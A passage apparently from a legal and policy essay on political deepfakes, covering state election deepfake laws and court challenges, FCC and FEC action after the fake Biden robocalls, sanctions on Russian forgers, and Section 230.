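They challenge the marketplace of ideas by citing experiments on the illusory truth effect, in which people become more likely to believe a false statement after seeing it repeatedly. A correction that repeats the lie may therefore help spread it. They also argue that some fakes leave the victim with nothing useful to say. Their example is a sexual deepfake, but a politician can face the same problem. *Still Waters Run Deep(fakes)* (Wilkerson, 2021) quotes Michael McFaul, a former American ambassador to Russia, who said that an altered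 video had shown him with a convicted paedophile. McFaul asked, "You go on Twitter and argue you're not a pedophile?"

Civil libertarians such as Nadine Strossen, a former president of the American Civil Liberties Union, answer that governments have repeatedly used speech laws against dissenters, and that minorities have the most to fear from a new law because they have the least influence over how officials enforce it. Franks and Waldman accept much of this history, which includes the Sedition Acts and the punishment of students who wore armbands against the Vietnam War, but they reply that a good law is still possible. They point out that criminal law has often oppressed women, yet nobody concludes that rape should be legal. They add that doing nothing also favours the powerful, because an online mob can silence a woman without help from the state.

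The argument for legal limits is much stronger for sexual deepfakes than for campaign deepfakes. A sexual deepfake contains no idea that anyone needs to debate, and its victim may have no audience for a reply. A candidate for the Senate has a press office, an advertising budget and reporters who want a response. Biased enforcement is also a greater risk with campaign deepfakes, because the people who write and enforce election laws are politicians or answer to politicians.

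The evidence on corrections does not clearly favour either side. Schiff and colleagues found that a fact-check worked against a false denial, but Clark and Lewandowsky found that warnings about a fake confession often failed.

### Texas and California in 2019

In 2019, law professor Rebecca Green proposed that states ban fabricated recordings of candidates, which she called "counterfeit campaign speech". Texas and California both passed laws of this kind that year, but the two laws differed greatly.

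| | Texas SB 751 | California AB 730 |
|---|---|---|
| Medium | Video | Images, audio and video |
| Period before the vote | 30 days | 60 days |
| Required intent | To deceive, and to injure a candidate or influence the result | Actual malice, and intent to injure a candidate's reputation or deceive voters |
| Exceptions | None listed | Labelled fakes, satire and parody, some news coverage |
| Penalty | Up to a year in jail and a $4,000 fine | No criminal penalty, but the candidate can seek damages and a court order |

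The Texas law applied only to video, so it would not have covered the Slovak recording or the call to New Hampshire voters that used a clone of Joe Biden's voice. California's law covered audio. It also came closer to what Chesney and Citron had recommended, because it exempted satire and let only the candidate sue, so officials could not prosecute someone for a parody they disliked.

Both laws covered some fakes made without AI. Texas defined a "deep fake video" as one made to deceive that appears to show a real person doing something that did not happen, so a film of a lookalike could qualify. California's law covered "intentionally manipulated" recordings. It could have applied to a slowed-down video like the one of Nancy Pelosi, if the target was a candidate and the election was less than 60 days away.

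Limiting these laws to a short period before an election makes sense if the main danger is a fake released too late for the candidate to answer. A longer period would cover more fakes, but it would also restrict speech when the candidate could easily respond.

### How the later laws differ

More than half of the states had passed laws on deepfakes in elections by January 2026, according to a count by the consumer group Public Citizen reported in The Washington Times (2026). These laws are either bans, which make it illegal to publish certain fakes, or disclosure rules, which allow them if they carry a label. Minnesota followed Texas in passing a ban, but most of the later laws are disclosure rules. The four laws discussed below have all led to court cases.

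| Law | What it does | When it applies | Result in court |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minnesota (2023, amended 2024) | Bans fakes, with no exception for labels or satire | In the 90 days before a party's nominating convention, and once absentee voting has begun | Judge refused to block it in January 2025 |
| California AB 2839 (2024) | Bans deceptive fakes, but allows labelled satire | From 120 days before an election | Struck down in August 2025 |
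| Hawaii Act 191 (2024) | Requires a label on deceptive political ads | From early February to the general election in even years | Struck down in January 2026 |
| Montana SB 25 (2025) | Requires a label on AI ads meant to injure a candidate or party or deceive a voter | 60 days before an election | Blocked for two plaintiffs in September 2026 |

The Supreme Court has upheld rules that make political advertisers say who they are, and a disclosure rule sounds much milder than a ban. But a large notice at the start of a parody spoils the joke. A campaign may also treat a labelling requirement as a penalty for using AI, because viewers in the experiment by Babwah Brennen and colleagues thought less of candidates whose ads carried an AI label.

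### California and the Harris parody

Christopher Kohls, who makes political parodies, posted a fake campaign ad in 2024 that used a clone of Kamala Harris's voice to mock her. Elon Musk shared it on X. According to Bloomberg Government's *Musk-Challenged California Anti-Deepfake Law Struck by Judge*, Governor Gavin Newsom responded that manipulating a voice like this "should be illegal". On 17 September Newsom signed AB 2839, and Kohls sued the same day.

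Chesney and Citron had warned that politicians would use a deepfake law against parodies of people they supported. Governor Newsom, a Democrat, later publicly connected such a law to a parody of his party's candidate for president. He may have sincerely thought the video would deceive people, but that sincerity makes the power risky, because officials may more easily see deception in a joke about their own side.

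California argued that the law punished only knowing falsehoods that cause real harm, and that it left room for parody. In *Kohls v. Bonta*, Judge John Mendez disagreed and blocked most of the law on 2 October 2024. He found that counterspeech was a less restrictive option, since people can answer a misleading video with the truth. The law required labels on satire to be as large as the largest text in the video, and Mendez pointed out that the label would fill the screen on a video like Kohls's. He left in force a requirement to disclose manipulation in audio-only messages, which suggests that he objected less to a label that a speaker could realistically use.

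Judge Mendez ruled against the law itself in *Kohls v. Bonta* on 29 August 2025. He held that it discriminated by content, viewpoint and speaker, so it had to pass strict scrutiny, which it failed. Mendez accepted that deepfakes "arguably pose significant risks to electoral integrity" (quoted in The Washington Times, 2025) but did not think censorship could solve the problem. He also struck down a companion law that required large platforms to remove or label election deepfakes, because it conflicted with Section 230.

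AB 2839 was much broader than California's 2019 law. It applied for twice as long before an election, and it let anyone who received a deceptive video sue for damages. The maker of a widely seen parody could therefore face lawsuits from a large number of viewers, including supporters of the politician it mocked. Mendez's decision is good evidence that a law like this will fail in court, but weaker evidence about one that only the injured candidate can sue under.

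### Hawaii's nine-month rule

Judge Shanlyn Park struck down Hawaii's law on 30 January 2026, the last working day before its restrictions were due to begin for that year's elections. The Babylon Bee, a conservative satire site that had also sued over California's law, brought the case. *Hawaii Deceptive Election-Related Deepfake Disclaimer Requirement Struck Down* (2026), a post on The Volokh Conspiracy, a blog written mostly by law professors, includes long extracts from the ruling.

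Hawaii's Act 191 covered ads that would make a reasonable viewer believe a person had said or done something they had not. The act banned distributing them in reckless disregard of the risk of harming a candidate or changing how people voted. Labeled ads were legal, but a video's label had to stay on screen throughout, in letters as large as any other text. If the maker had altered existing footage, the ad also had to cite the original.

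Park first considered whether the law punished only speech that the First Amendment leaves unprotected. It did not, because fraud and defamation typically require actual harm, while this law required only a risk of it. She therefore applied strict scrutiny and asked whether Hawaii could protect its elections in ways that restricted less speech. She identified several:

- The state could answer deceptive ads with facts, or set up a body to track and flag them.
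- It could teach voters to recognise deceptive political content.
- It could enforce existing laws, such as those on defamation and on false claims that a candidate has withdrawn.

The state's expert said that deepfakes are realistic and memorable, and that they spread too fast for corrections to keep up. The Babylon Bee's expert replied that much the same is true of written misinformation and cited research in which fact-checks by ordinary users reduced the spread of false posts. Park found that counterspeech "appears to be a viable, less restrictive alternative".

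Hawaii could have made a better case for a law that covered a shorter period. Act 191 applied for about nine months, and a candidate targeted by a deepfake in March has plenty of time to reply. The state therefore could not justify most of what it restricted by relying on the decisional chokepoint, the short period before a vote when there is too little time to correct a falsehood.

Park's argument was weaker where she treated education as an easy substitute. The state's own expert agreed that media literacy helps, and objected mainly to the cost. But experiments by Ternovski and colleagues suggest that a state could add to the liar's dividend by simply telling voters to be suspicious.

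She also found the law too vague. Speakers had to guess whether an ad created a "risk" of changing votes, which is the purpose of nearly every political ad, and officials could decide differently depending on whom the ad attacked.

### Minnesota's ban

Minnesota has one of the strictest laws in the country against deepfakes in campaigns. It makes no exception for labelled fakes or satire, although it covers only fakes realistic enough for a reasonable person to believe. Offenders can go to jail, and a convicted candidate can lose the nomination or the office.

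Kohls sued over this law too, together with Mary Franson, a Republican state legislator. In January 2025 Judge Laura Provinzino refused to block it while the case continued. She found that Kohls was not at risk of prosecution because his videos were obviously parody. Franson had waited more than a year to sue, which made it hard to argue that the matter was urgent. The judge did not decide whether the ban was constitutional, so her ruling is not evidence that strict deepfake laws can survive a constitutional challenge.

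The state's expert on the dangers of AI misinformation, Jeff Hancock of Stanford, submitted a declaration citing articles that did not exist. He had used an AI model to help write it. Provinzino refused to consider the declaration.

X filed its own lawsuit against Minnesota in April 2025. It argued that the threat of criminal penalties would push platforms to delete lawful political posts whenever they were unsure whether a post was a deepfake. Critics of the TAKE IT DOWN Act worry about the same incentive, but here the posts are about candidates, and the pressure is greatest just before people vote.

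### Montana's rule on negative ads

Dan Bartel, a former Republican state legislator, is treasurer of a political committee called Accountability in State Government. In the spring of 2026 the committee sent mailers with altered photographs that showed three candidates with pride flags and buttons giving their preferred pronouns, according to KTVQ's *Montana law restricting AI-generated political content heard in federal court* (2026). All three complained to the state's Commissioner of Political Practices, Chris Gallus, who opened an investigation. Bartel and the committee sued on 6 May.

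Montana's law requires a disclaimer on an AI-generated ad only if the ad shows a candidate or party and aims to damage their reputation or "otherwise deceive a voter", according to MediaPost's *Montana Deepfake Law Likely Unconstitutional, Judge Rules* (2026). An attack on an opponent is therefore much more likely to need a label than a flattering picture of an ally made with the same software.

The state had trouble defending this difference. According to HLLI's *Reply Brief in Support of Plaintiffs’ Motion for Preliminary Injunction* (2026), it did not dispute that the law treated speech differently according to its content and viewpoint. HLLI, the Hamilton Lincoln Law Institute, represents Bartel and also represented Kohls in California. The plaintiffs also objected to the exemption for news organisations, complaining that "institutional media may traffic in deepfakes" while independent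 political speakers may not, according to Kiowa County Press' *Digitally altered political mailers spur lawsuit over Montana AI law*. That complaint is a little unfair, because a news programme may need to show a fake to expose it.

Gallus then changed his mind about the mailers. According to HLLI, he concluded that they "fall squarely" within the law's exemption for satire and said he would dismiss the complaints. Judge Susan Watters ruled that Bartel and the committee still had good reason to fear enforcement, as Lutey (2026) explains in *Federal court blocks Montana's AI campaign ad law*. Provinzino had turned Kohls away because his parodies were obviously legal, and the same reasoning might have ended this case. But Minnesota had never investigated Kohls, while Montana had already investigated Bartel for material that its own regulator came to regard as satire.

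On 16 September 2026 Watters blocked the state from enforcing the law against the plaintiffs. She accepted that protecting elections is a compelling interest but found that the law was not narrowly tailored to it, according to AI Challenge Watch's *Accountability in State Government v. Knudsen* (2026). The order is preliminary, so it rests on her judgment that the plaintiffs will probably win.

The ruling also protects only those who sued. Watters cited *Trump v. CASA*, a 2025 Supreme Court decision that limits federal judges' power to block a policy for people who have not sued. Bartel's committee could send out unlabelled AI ads before the November election, but a rival committee that did so still risked prosecution. If other judges follow this approach, a deepfake law could remain in force for most people long after a court has found it probably unconstitutional.

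### Would a narrower law survive?

The laws that judges have blocked were all broader than the kind Chesney and Citron thought might survive. A narrow law could cover only realistic recordings of a candidate that someone knows are fake but presents as genuine to deceive voters. It could apply for a few weeks before the vote, exempt satire and labelled fakes, and let only the candidate sue. California's 2019 law came close to this. The rulings on AB 2839, Act 191 and SB 25 do not settle whether such a narrow law is constitutional.

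A narrower law would make some of the judges' objections much weaker. It would replace Hawaii's vague standard of risk with a requirement of actual knowledge, and it would not let strangers sue over a joke. The Babylon Bee's lawyers told Park that Hawaii could have limited lawsuits to candidates who had suffered actual harm from unprotected falsehoods, but they were arguing for striking down the existing law and might well attack the narrower one too.

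Viewpoint discrimination would be harder to avoid. A law that covers only damaging fakes favours praise over criticism. If it also covered flattering fakes, a candidate could be taken to court for publishing an AI picture of himself with a larger crowd. One solution is to forbid impersonation without consent, whether the fake flatters or insults the person. A candidate could then use AI on his own image, but nobody could pass off a fake recording of someone else as real.

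Older cases are less encouraging for the states. In 2014 a federal appeals court struck down a Minnesota law against knowingly false statements about ballot questions. In 2024 the highest criminal court in Texas struck down a law that made it a crime to disguise the source of a campaign message. The Texas decision is especially discouraging because lying about the source is close to impersonation, which Chesney and Citron considered one of the safest things to prohibit.

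Even if a narrow law survived, it might come too late to help. A fake released two days before an election leaves a judge two days to hear both sides and order its removal. American courts are very reluctant to stop speech, particularly political speech, before a full hearing, and by the time they rule, the election is over. The law would probably work better as a deterrent for campaigns and consultants who expect to be identified than against an anonymous forger like the one in Slovakia.

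The federal appeals court for the Ninth Circuit covers California, Hawaii and Montana, and the Eighth Circuit's covers Minnesota. The rulings by Mendez, Park and Watters do not bind judges in other cases, so legislators would learn considerably more from a decision by either appeals court.

### Punishing deception whatever the technology

Hawaii's law applied only to media made with certain digital technologies. A campaign could have hired a lookalike to stage the same false scene without breaking the law. That limit is hard to justify if the purpose is to protect voters, who are no better off being deceived by an actor than by software. Britt Paris and Joan Donovan's work on cheap fakes leads to the same objection, because an old video with a false caption can do as much damage as a new one made with AI.

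States could instead punish particular kinds of deception, whatever the method. Lies about how to vote are the best target. In *Minnesota Voters Alliance v. Mansky* (2018), the Supreme Court said it did not doubt that a state may prohibit messages meant to mislead voters about voting requirements and procedures. Hawaii already bans knowingly false information about the time, date, place or means of voting, and about a candidate's withdrawal. A similar law would cover the Irish fake in which Catherine Connolly appeared to withdraw from the race, as well as a typed announcement on forged letterhead.

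These subjects are suitable for a criminal law because the facts are easy to establish and leave officials little room for political judgment. It was simple to determine whether Connolly had withdrawn, but Talarico's supporters and opponents would disagree about whether the Genesis ad gave a false impression of his faith.

If legislators drop the reference to AI, they may write a law against campaign lies in general. Such a law would treat all technologies equally, but it would restrict far more speech than a deepfake law and give officials the power that *Alvarez* was meant to deny them. Omitting the technology therefore helps only if the law is limited to a narrow, specified form of deception.

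Blitz would object that forged evidence deserves its own rule, and a state could write one without mentioning AI. It could prohibit passing off a fabricated recording of a candidate as genuine, whether the maker used a neural network, an editing program or an actor. This rule would cover the Slovak recording, and also the slowed-down Pelosi video if the person sharing it knew about the edit. It probably would not cover Bartel's mailers or the Genesis ad, because few people would take them for real records of an event. Most of the AI advertising in the 2026 midterms would remain legal.

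Prosecutors have tried to use general election laws against a deepfake. New Hampshire charged Steve Kramer, the consultant behind the fake Biden call, with voter suppression and impersonating a candidate. Kramer admitted arranging the call but argued that the recording never named Biden and that Biden had not entered the state's primary, which the national party had refused to recognise. In June 2025 a jury acquitted him on every count.

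## Federal agencies and sanctions against foreign makers

Steve Kramer was acquitted but still faced a $6 million fine from the Federal Communications Commission (FCC). Chesney and Citron had expected the FCC, the FTC and the Federal Election Commission (FEC) to be of little help against deepfakes.

### The FTC and fake endorsements

Chesney and Citron thought the FTC could act against a deepfake used to sell something, such as a fake video of a film star praising a diet pill. The star could also sue over the use of her face. The FTC would be more useful if she couldn't or wouldn't sue, or if the video faked something other than a person's words, because then there might be no obvious plaintiff.

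They saw much less room for it in politics. *Deep Fakes* quotes David Vladeck, a former head of the FTC's consumer protection bureau, who pointed out that people plant fake news to make others believe an idea, not buy a product.

In February 2024 the FTC adopted a rule against impersonating businesses, government bodies and government officers. The agency could already sue impersonators for deception, but a 2021 Supreme Court decision had made it harder to recover victims' money. The new rule lets it seek refunds and civil penalties in federal court. The rule would cover a fraudster who clones a bank manager's voice to get a customer's password, but it might not cover one who clones a grandson's voice to ask for bail money, because the grandson is neither a business nor an official.

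The FTC proposed to close that gap by covering private individuals too. It also asked whether to hold companies liable for supplying tools they had reason to know people would use for impersonation. It had adopted neither change when the Biden administration left office in January 2025.

Vladeck's point still applies because the rule covers only impersonation in or affecting commerce. Kramer's recording impersonated the president but was not used to sell anything. The FTC's largest responsibility for deepfakes, enforcing the 48-hour removal requirement for sexual images, came from a new statute rather than the powers it had in 2019.

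### The FCC and cloned voices on the telephone

Chesney and Citron concluded that the FCC could do little about deepfakes beyond discouraging them on radio and television, even though it seemed the natural agency to police them. The FCC regulates broadcasters, but it had never claimed authority over what people post on sites like Facebook.

They did not discuss telephone calls, where the FCC eventually acted. The Telephone Consumer Protection Act of 1991 restricts calls that use an "artificial or prerecorded voice". On 8 February 2024, 18 days after the New Hampshire calls, the FCC ruled unanimously that this phrase covers AI-generated voices.

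The FCC overstated its ruling when it announced that it had made AI voices in robocalls illegal. Callers may still use them with consent, which telemarketers must get in writing, as Inside Global Tech's *FCC Confirms TCPA Artificial or Prerecorded Voice Restrictions Apply to AI Technologies* (2024) explains. Political campaigns can also make a few recorded calls to home landlines without consent. The statute already covered Kramer's message because it was a recording, whether the voice was human or AI-generated. The ruling matters more for software that holds a conversation in a cloned voice, and it also covers live agents who control such a voice during a call.

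### What the New Hampshire calls cost

The FCC fined Kramer for falsifying the caller ID, not for cloning a voice. The Truth in Caller ID Act of 2009 forbids displaying a false number with intent to defraud or cause harm. Kramer had the calls show the number of a former chair of the state Democratic Party who was helping to run the Biden write-in campaign. Confused voters called the former chair back.

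Kramer's contractor made 9,581 calls. FCC staff verified 3,000 of them, and the commission set a penalty of $1,000 for each, then doubled the total to $6 million because the conduct was so serious. At the same rate, the penalty for all the calls would have exceeded $19 million. The FCC's *Forfeiture Order* (2024) treats the imitation of Biden as evidence that Kramer meant to defraud voters. An imitation by a human impersonator could have served as the same evidence. Calls that used the cloned voice but showed Kramer's own number would not have broken the law against caller ID spoofing.

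The calls led to several other proceedings:

| Who | Proceeding | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Kramer | FCC | $6 million fine, which he said he would not pay |
| Kramer | State criminal trial | Acquittal on 11 felony and 11 misdemeanour counts |
| Kramer | Federal lawsuit by the League of Women Voters and three voters | Default judgment, damages for the three voters and a permanent nationwide injunction |
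| Lingo Telecom, which put calls onto the phone network | FCC | $1 million settlement and stricter checks on its customers |
| Voice Broadcasting and Life Corporation, which sent the calls for Kramer | The same federal lawsuit | Settlement acknowledging that the call could have intimidated voters |

Kramer told the Associated Press that he would not pay the FCC (Ramer, 2025, *New Hampshire jury acquits consultant behind AI robocalls mimicking Biden*). He may never have to, because the FCC's fines do not bind anyone on their own. The Supreme Court upheld the system of fines for that reason in June 2026, by eight votes to one. The Congressional Research Service's *FCC v. AT&T* (2026) explains that a person who refuses to pay owes nothing, and no interest builds up, until the Justice Department sues and wins. The person has a right to a jury trial that considers the case afresh. The department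 has five years from the FCC's order to sue, which in Kramer's case gives it until the end of September 2029.

The court found for the League of Women Voters and the other plaintiffs on all four claims, including one under the Voting Rights Act of 1965, and barred Kramer from sending deceptive AI-generated political robocalls. The League calls the judgment a critical precedent. The injunction binds Kramer even though he never appeared, but because nobody argued his side, the judgment is much less useful as a guide to how a court would treat a defendant who fights the case.

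Earlier fines had not deterred Kramer. Perkins Coie, a law firm, lists two previous FCC penalties for political robocalls, $10 million in 2020 and $5 million in 2023. He apparently expected to escape notice. According to the magician who made the recording, Kramer said nobody could trace the call because of the false number. The morning after the calls, Kramer texted him a news story about them with the word "shhhhhhh". Kramer admitted his part only after the magician had gone to the press, which fits poorly with his claim that he was sounding a public alarm.

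He was wrong about tracing. A call passes from one phone company to the next, and each can identify the customer it came from. Investigators had followed the chain back through Lingo and Life within 17 days. Calls are therefore much easier to trace than videos posted anonymously online, which suggests that phone companies can be deterred. Lingo has a business to lose and needs to stay on good terms with the FCC. A $1 million settlement gives companies like it a reason to check who their customers are, even if future callers are no more cautious than Kramer was.

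### A proposal to label broadcast ads

In July 2024 the FCC voted three to two, on party lines, to propose labels for political ads on radio and television. Stations would have had to ask advertisers whether an ad contained AI-generated material, air a notice immediately before or during the ad, and record the answer in their public files, according to the law firm Pillsbury.

ABC News' *FCC pursues new rules for AI in political ads* reports that Sean Cooksey, the FEC's Republican chairman, had warned the FCC that parts of its plan fell under the FEC's sole authority and would cause chaos in campaigns. Brendan Carr, one of the FCC's two Republicans, objected to changing the rules at "the eleventh hour". In his *Statement of Commissioner Brendan Carr, Dissenting* (2024), he also linked the proposal to an effort by the Democratic National Committee.

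The proposal had little chance after Carr became the FCC's chairman in January 2025. Its effect would have been modest anyway, because the same ad could have run without a label on social media, where a voter was at least as likely to see it. The rule would also have applied to an ad that used AI only for a harmless background shot.

### The FEC's old rule and its missing members

Chesney and Citron saw more room for action at the FEC, which enforces campaign finance law. The agency does not judge whether ads are true, but it requires advertisers to say who paid for them. The Supreme Court has accepted rules of that kind, so they thought a duty to disclose that a recording was fake might also survive a court challenge. Such a duty would still miss a lot, because someone who wants to pass off a forgery as leaked footage won't present it as an ad, and in 2019 the big online platforms were largely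 outside the FEC's disclosure rules.

The consumer group Public Citizen petitioned the FEC in July 2023 for a rule confirming that an existing ban on "fraudulent misrepresentation" applied to deliberately deceptive AI content, unless the ad clearly disclosed the use of AI. The commission received more than 2,000 comments. On 19 September 2024, it declined to start writing a rule and issued an interpretation instead. The FEC's *Commission approves Notification of Disposition, Interpretive Rule on artificial intelligence* (2024) explains that the ban is "technology neutral", so it covers AI in the same way as a forged signature.

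The ban is narrow. One part bars candidates and their agents from pretending to speak for another candidate or party in a damaging way. The other bars anyone from posing as a candidate or party to raise money. Neither part covers most of the fakes that have caused alarm. Kramer raised no money and said he had not acted for any candidate. The nonprofit that made six fakes of James Talarico was not a candidate either. Ken Paxton was a candidate, but his ad openly mocked Talarico, which probably does not count as pretending to speak for him.

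In *FEC's Spineless 'Compromise' Proposal Leaves U.S. Elections Vulnerable*, Public Citizen accused the commission of being ready to "punt" on a simple request. The interpretation passed by five votes to one, but the American Association of Political Consultants wrote in *FEC Issues No New Rulemaking in the use of AI* that it lacks the force of law. In their statement on the interpretive rule, Democratic commissioners Dara Lindenbaum and Shana Broussard defended it as a "small piece of the puzzle". That description was fair, because the rule removed an excuse a candidate might have offered but did not make any new kind of fake illegal.

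Seven months later the FEC lost the power to enforce even this. It needs four of its six members to act, and since 1 May 2025 it has had fewer. NOTUS's *Trump Put the FEC on Ice; Its Return Remains an Open Question* (2026) reports that the agency could not investigate, issue fines, write rules or hold public meetings. President Trump named two Republicans in February 2026, but the Senate took no final vote before the midterms. In October CBS News found that the FEC was down to two members while campaigns were spending tens of millions of dollars on AI ads.

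Garrett (2025), an analyst at the Congressional Research Service, notes that the FEC can still enforce the law once it regains a quorum, and that the Justice Department can bring criminal cases in the meantime. A Senate committee approved the two nominees on 1 December 2026, again on party lines, as Greenwood (2026) reports in *Trump's FEC Nominees Will Finally Get a Senate Vote*. The full Senate planned to vote on 7 December, according to Greenwood's *FEC on the Cusp of Regaining Quorum as Senate Prepares to Vote* (2026). Two new members would bring the total to four, and because the FEC needs four votes to open an investigation or make a rule, any one member could block either.

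### Force and covert action

These agencies can do little about deepfake makers in countries such as Russia, and American prosecutors can seldom bring them to court. Chesney and Citron therefore looked at ways to penalize them without a trial.

During an armed conflict, the military could break into an enemy's networks to learn about a fake before its release, or to disable the computers that produce it. It could also attack the people or buildings involved, subject to the law of war. *Deep Fakes* notes in a footnote that armed forces may target civilians only while they take a direct part in the fighting, and that making a video would rarely qualify. Ukraine needed no such measures to counter the best-known wartime deepfake so far, a 2022 video of President Zelensky telling his soldiers to surrender. Zelensky disowned it in a real video the same day.

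Covert action, meaning operations abroad that the government does not acknowledge, does not require an armed conflict. Chesney and Citron suggest making small changes to the software that generates an opponent's fakes. Secrecy reduces the diplomatic damage but weakens deterrence, because a forger whose software keeps failing may not realise that anyone is punishing him.

The nearest public example involved the Internet Research Agency, a Russian company that had posed as Americans online during the 2016 election. According to The Washington Post, the US military's Cyber Command cut off the company's internet access on the day of the 2018 midterms. Trump later confirmed that he had approved an operation. Even a day's interruption can be valuable at a decisional chokepoint such as an election, because a fake released after the vote can't affect it. The operation did not deter the Russians for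 long, and by early 2020 people linked to the company were running fake American accounts from Ghana and Nigeria.

### Sanctions without hacking

The International Emergency Economic Powers Act lets a president freeze a foreigner's property in the United States and forbid Americans to do business with them. The president must first declare a national emergency over an unusual and extraordinary threat from abroad.

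In 2015 President Obama declared a national emergency over malicious "cyber-enabled" activities. After the 2016 election he extended the order to people who tampered with, altered or misappropriated information to interfere in elections. The extended order plainly covered Russia's theft of Democratic Party emails. It less clearly covered someone who made things up and posted them.

The Trump administration's use of the order against the Internet Research Agency in March 2018 suggested that lying online was enough to justify sanctions. But the Treasury also mentioned that the company had misused Americans' personal information, so the case did not settle whether lying alone was enough. Chesney and Citron wanted a new emergency declaration that covered foreign attempts to inject falsehoods into American politics, with or without hacking.

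President Trump issued Executive Order 13848 on 12 September 2018, two months after the date on the draft of "Deep Fakes: A Looming Challenge for Privacy, Democracy, and National Security". The order is similar to the one the article proposes, but it covers only acts by or for a foreign government that concern an American election or public confidence in elections. When the article was published in December 2019, its discussion of sanctions still described the law as of summer 2018.

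| Legal basis | What it covers | What it may miss |
|---|---|---|
| Executive Order 13694 (2015, extended 2016) | Cyber-enabled acts, including altering or misappropriating information to interfere in elections | Fakes made and spread without hacking |
| Chesney and Citron's proposal | Foreign falsehoods aimed at American political debate | Fakes made inside the United States |
| Executive Order 13848 (2018) | Covert or deceptive interference in American elections for a foreign government | Private forgers, and fakes about subjects other than elections |
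| Executive Order 14024 (2021) | Harmful acts for the Russian government, including election interference | Every other country |

In September 2020 the Treasury used the 2018 order to sanction Andrii Derkach, a Ukrainian member of parliament whom it called a Russian agent, for releasing edited audio tapes to discredit American officials before the presidential election. The tapes were closer to cheap fakes than to deepfakes. The case shows that the government no longer had to find a hack before imposing sanctions.

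On 31 December 2024 the Treasury used the order against the Center for Geopolitical Expertise, a Moscow group that it said worked with Russian military intelligence. It accused the group of paying for deepfakes about candidates in the 2024 election and of manipulating a video to smear a vice-presidential candidate. Six years earlier, Chesney and Citron had imagined nearly the same case and proposed a legal basis for such sanctions.

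The sanctions probably did not hurt the group much. They came eight weeks after the election, and a group funded by Russian military intelligence probably keeps little money in American banks. According to the Treasury, it had also built its own server for its AI tools so that foreign hosting companies could not cut it off. Sanctions also cannot stop Americans from watching or sharing a video, because the statute exempts information from the president's powers.

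The network's later activity also suggests that the sanctions did not stop the people they named. In May 2025, VIGINUM, the French agency that tracks foreign digital interference, reported on a Russian operation known as Storm-1516, which it linked to the Moscow group. It counted 77 campaigns between August 2023 and early March 2025, including some aimed at Germany's February 2025 election. The sanctions may still have made the work more expensive or deterred other forgers, but deterrence is hard to detect because fakes that were never made leave no evidence.

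As with Lingo, the government has had more success with companies that stand between foreign makers and their audiences. In September 2024 the Justice Department seized 32 web addresses used by a Russian campaign, some of which hosted copies of real news sites. The Russians could register new addresses, but they had to rebuild their audience each time.

### The offices that traced foreign fakes

Someone has to work out where a fake came from before anyone can sanction its maker or warn voters. In October 2024, a video seemed to show a man tearing up ballots for Trump in Bucks County, Pennsylvania. County officials said the same day that it was fake, and a day later the FBI and two other federal agencies blamed Russia. Because the video appeared less than two weeks before the election, a quick response mattered more than any later penalty.

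The Trump administration has since closed or cut back most of the offices that did this work:

- In February 2025 Attorney General Pam Bondi disbanded the FBI's Foreign Influence Task Force.
- That month the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, which helps states protect their elections, put staff who had worked on disinformation on leave.
- In April 2025 Secretary of State Marco Rubio closed the State Department's office on foreign disinformation.
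- In August 2025 Tulsi Gabbard, the director of national intelligence, announced plans to wind down the Foreign Malign Influence Center and move its core work elsewhere.

Officials gave two main reasons. Bondi wanted to free resources for more urgent work and prevent political abuse of the FBI's powers, and Gabbard called the center redundant. Rubio accused his department's office of helping to silence Americans. This criticism stems from the years before 2025, when federal agencies talked to social media companies about false posts, many of them by Americans.

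The complaint has some basis. Before the 2020 election, the FBI warned platforms to expect leaks of hacked material. When the New York Post published emails from a laptop belonging to Joe Biden's son Hunter, Twitter blocked the story and Facebook limited its spread. Former intelligence officials said the emails looked like a Russian operation, but the laptop was genuine. People who expected a foreign fake had helped suppress authentic material, much as the theory of the liar's dividend would predict. In *Murthy v. Missouri* (2024), the Supreme Court held that plaintiffs challenging the government's contacts with platforms lacked standing, so it did not decide whether officials had violated the Constitution.

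Critics of the closures, including Democratic senators such as Mark Warner, reply that foreign governments have not stopped their work and that states cannot trace it alone. Emerson Brooking of the Atlantic Council disputed that the center was redundant, because Congress had wanted it to coordinate agencies that were duplicating one another's work.

The critics have the better argument about tracing. The government could bar officials from asking platforms to remove Americans' posts and still let them announce that a video came from Russian intelligence. Trust is the harder problem, because these offices answer to a president who may be a candidate or the leader of a candidate's party. A finding that a recording damaging to that candidate is a foreign fake would help the candidate, and voters would have few ways to check it.

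Executive Order 13848 still depends on this work. Under the order, the director of national intelligence has 45 days after each federal election to assess whether foreign governments interfered, and the Treasury uses such findings to decide whom to sanction. The deadline for the 2026 midterms is 18 December.

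## Platform liability and platform rules

Lingo Telecom paid $1 million for transmitting Steve Kramer's calls. A website that shows a fake video to a much larger audience usually pays nothing, because Section 230 protects it from most lawsuits over what its users post. Chesney and Citron wanted Congress to change this because the platform is often the only party a victim can find. They also hoped platforms would do more without a court order.

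### How Section 230 treats a fake video

Section 230(c)(1) forbids courts to treat a platform as the publisher or speaker of information that someone else provided. Suppose an anonymous user posts a fake video of a teacher hitting a pupil. The teacher reports it, the platform leaves it up, and the school dismisses her. She could sue a newspaper for defamation as the publisher if it had printed the same accusation, but she can't sue the platform that way, even though she reported the video. *Deep Fakes* cites cases in which courts protected websites that had republished material knowing it was illegal.

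If the platform does remove the video, the user might sue and claim that it was satire. Section 230(c)(2) protects the platform here too, provided it acted in good faith to screen out offensive material. Congress added this protection because earlier rulings had made it legally safer for companies not to screen content. In 1991 a federal court held that CompuServe, which did not screen what it carried, was not responsible for a defamatory newsletter. Four years later a New York court held Prodigy responsible for a user's defamatory comments, partly because the company filtered its bulletin boards for profanity.

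Section 230 requires good faith only when it protects a platform for removing content. Courts have read its protection for hosting users' content broadly, so a platform gets it whether or not it tries to stop abuse. Chesney and Citron argue that the sponsors of a law meant to help clean up the internet would have found this absurd.

Some claims are exempt from Section 230, but few of them would help the teacher:

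| Claim | Does Section 230 protect the platform? |
|---|---|
| Defamation, false light or emotional distress | Yes |
| Copyright, if the maker copied a photograph she took | No, though a different law protects platforms that act on takedown notices |
| State right of publicity, if an advertiser used her face | Courts disagree |
| Federal crime | No, but only prosecutors can bring charges |
| Sex trafficking, if the platform knowingly assisted it | No, since 2018 |

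Another exemption covers the Electronic Communications Privacy Act, which mostly concerns intercepted messages. If the fake were sexual, the platform would now have to remove it within 48 hours of a valid request.

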